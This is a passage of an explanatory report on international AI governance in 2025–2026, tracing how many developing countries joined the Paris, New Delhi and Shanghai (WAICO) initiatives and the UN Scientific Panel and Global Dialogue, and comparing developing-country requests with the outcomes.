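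Both signed the declaration of the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Published totals differ because countries kept joining. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers, including two organisations. A later list, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 90 countries. Of these, 29 are among UNCTAD's 118. The Week also reported that about 118 countries attended the summit, but that figure is unrelated to UNCTAD's.

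The agreement signed in Shanghai founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Twenty-eight of UNCTAD's 118 countries are on the full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

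| Text | Signatories from the 118 | New to the count | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 4 | 4 | 114 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 29 | 27 | 87 |
| Shanghai agreement, July 2026 | 28 | 16 | 71 |

The 71 countries still outside make up 37 per cent of the UN's membership, down from 61 per cent in the original count. If any of them joined WAICO between August and December, the number would be lower still.

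| UN regional group | Outside in 2024 | Outside in July 2026 | Countries still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 32 | Angola, Benin, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cabo Verde, Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Gabon, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mauritania, Namibia, Niger, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Tunisia, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
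| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 24 | Afghanistan, Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kiribati, Kuwait, Lebanon, Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Mongolia, Nauru, North Korea, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Syria, Timor-Leste, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Tuvalu, Vanuatu, Yemen |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 15 | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Grenada, Haiti, Honduras, Jamaica, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
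| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | None |

Most large countries now take part in at least one initiative. Bangladesh endorsed the New Delhi text and Pakistan signed in Shanghai, so the world's eight most populous countries are all included. Small and poor countries have been less likely to join. Of the 12 Pacific island states among the 118, only Fiji has signed any of the three texts. Of the 43 least developed countries that were outside in 2024, 29 still are, or about two thirds, compared with just over half of the other 75 countries.

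### How firm is the figure of 71?

The total depends heavily on the New Delhi Declaration and the Shanghai agreement. Leaving out either one alone would put 87 countries outside. Leaving out the Paris statement would add only Djibouti and Thailand.

The African Union Commission, the union's executive arm, signed the Paris statement, but the Advisory Body's rules don't allow its signature to count for the member states. A plain reading of the Paris list doesn't support counting it that way either, because the entry for the European Commission adds "and the 27 member states", while the African Union Commission appears alone. If the signature did count for every member state, it would bring in all 32 remaining African countries and leave only 39 countries outside, all of them in Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean.

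The statement on AI that the United States and 34 other countries signed in June 2026 is a borderline case of a governance initiative. They signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The text, available in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, covers economic security and trusted supply as well as policy. But it also commits the signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is a position on governance, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bahrain and Qatar both signed, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), so counting the statement would reduce the number of countries still outside to 69 at most.

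UNCTAD also found that only the G7 countries were party to all seven initiatives it counted. The Paris, New Delhi and Shanghai texts bring the total to ten, and no country is now party to all of them, because no G7 member has joined WAICO. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan are party to nine, the most of any country. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are party to eight.

### The UN's universal forums

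None of this includes what happened inside the UN, where every state is entitled to take part. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the Advisory Body had recommended. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five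 UN regions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

The panel's preliminary report estimated that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. The panel attributed the AI divide to differences in countries' ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. Small governments therefore get an assessment they could not easily have produced themselves, but no policy proposals to take into negotiations.

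The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. El Salvador is one of the 71 countries still outside the major initiatives, so a country can be counted as outside even while it helps lead the UN's main discussion of AI governance.

Accounts of attendance conflict. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes that soon after the meeting the co-chairs had reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The summary is the best source, since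 it came later and gives an exact number of delegations. The figure of 193 is probably the number of states that had the right to attend.

At least 30 UN members stayed away. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, exactly 30 did, so at least 88 of the 118 countries sent a delegation, including at least 41 of the 71. After Geneva, UNCTAD's description of the 118 as absent from global discussions is wrong for most of them.

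### What developing countries asked for and what they got

The UN held consultations for six months before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This result covers governments from every region, but it matches the priorities in the African Union's 2024 strategy.

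Organisations from the Global South asked for more specific things. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wanted governments to carry out their existing commitments with "financing & measurable progress" (South Centre, 2026). In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), two civil society coalitions asked for public investment in computing, an end to the extraction of Southern labour and minerals on poor terms, and action against corporate impunity. They also called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that would place heavier duties on the countries that have gained most.

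The table compares these requests with the New Delhi Declaration and the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified in Geneva, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Request | New Delhi Declaration | Co-chairs' areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to computing and infrastructure | Recognises that affordable access matters; takes note of a voluntary charter | Sustained investment is "essential" |
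| Skills and institutions | Takes note of voluntary principles on reskilling and a playbook | Countries need capacity as well as access |
| Finance with measurable targets | No sum or target | No sum or target |
| Rules for companies | Refers to voluntary measures led by industry | None |
| Conditions in data work and mining | No mention | No mention |

Issues that matter to developing countries are now prominent. The Bletchley text was about frontier AI, whereas the first commitment in the New Delhi text is wider access to AI resources. India, as the host, clearly contributed to that change, but it isn't a newcomer, since it was already party to four of the original seven initiatives. The list of endorsers can't show whether Bhutan or Suriname changed any of the text.

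Morocco's role in Paris is better evidence of a newcomer taking part. Morocco was one of nine founding members of a platform for public interest AI, along with Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform is meant to support open digital tools and help countries build capacity.

The New Delhi Declaration is weaker on how to achieve its goals. In six of its seven subject areas, the endorsers only "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without supporting it. They call the charter on access "voluntary and non-binding". A government that wants computing power can cite the declaration but cannot use it to demand anything from another government or a company.

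Wider agreement may also have required a weaker text. In Paris, signatories said they wanted to avoid market concentration and to make AI "human rights based". The New Delhi text mentions neither market concentration nor human rights. The United States, which did not sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi, and the omissions suit its preference for light regulation. However, American negotiators may not have asked for them, since China, Russia and others also had reasons to prefer a weaker text.

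The co-chairs' summary has even less legal weight, because it records what two ambassadors heard and binds no government. ITU had promised that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". They did have equal standing, but the meeting produced few outcomes for them to influence.

Civil society groups complained instead about who could speak. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions, many of whose members work in the Global South, praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. But they found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a voice and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas and to confirm speakers in good time.

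The coalitions also wanted the summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance, and to call for human rights checks before companies release their systems. The co-chairs included human rights and the protection of children among their areas of convergence, but not bans or mandatory checks.

### Members of a Chinese-led organisation

WAICO is the only one of the three new initiatives based on a treaty. Signing the treaty is a stronger commitment than endorsing a summit text, but the obligations concern running the organisation. A Council of members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists the priorities as capacity-building, matching countries' needs with suppliers of technology, and support for the UN's work on AI, none of which sets rules for companies that develop AI.

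The priorities are close to what many developing countries say they want. Algeria, Laos, Zambia and the other newcomers will also have a place in the body that decides how to pursue those priorities, which they never had in the G7 or the OECD. On paper, this is the largest gain in influence since UNCTAD's report.

The value of WAICO membership depends on matters that were unclear in the summer of 2026. Hárs (2026) noted in *WAICO emerges* on 18 July that the founding agreement had gone to the invited states but had not been published, so outsiders knew little about the budget or the terms of admission. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far more AI technology than any other member. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be truly pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

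Experts at a closed discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, were harsher. They saw the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and thought China had done more to build capacity by releasing open models. They also remarked on how few African countries had joined. This last criticism is only partly fair, because ten of the 29 founders were African and three more African countries signed the following week, but three quarters of the continent's countries are still outside.

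### No single Southern position

The newcomers have not formed a bloc. Kazakhstan signed in Paris, New Delhi and Shanghai, and also joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica that month too, but none of them has joined WAICO. India, the host in New Delhi, also stayed out of WAICO, which Hárs attributes partly to Pakistan's membership.

Governments also disagree about what rules should do. In UN debates in September 2026, Barbados called for rules that every state had helped to shape. Pakistan feared that efforts to slow AI down would become gatekeeping, with countries that already have the technology keeping it from others. Nigeria rejected an approach that puts risk first, and Argentina opposed regulating before harm appears.

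These differences do not match the split between countries that take part in a major initiative and those that don't. Barbados still takes part in none, and Pakistan joined only through WAICO. Nigeria and Argentina have taken part from the start, and Nigeria had accepted the Bletchley text despite the text's focus on risk. UNCTAD's argument that the 118 countries need a voice remains sound, but they are unlikely to take a single position.

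The United States takes a position close to Argentina's. Speaking in Geneva, White House adviser Katie Strickland stressed adoption and economic growth. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

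Each of the two powers offers developing countries access to technology on its own terms. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to advanced American models. Signing the American statement had given them no say in the decision to delay the model, a known weakness of the American offer.

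### The 2027 review

The Global Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside governments' high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has given the Scientific Panel a three-year term but has so far provided for only this one further session of the Dialogue. The Dialogue, which most of the 118 countries have attended, could therefore end before the panel does.

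More than 500 of the submissions before Geneva asked for it to continue. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard were divided. Several called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. One thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing initiatives instead of writing new frameworks. Under that approach, the 71 countries that belong to none of those initiatives would have a seat at the UN but no part in the work being coordinated.
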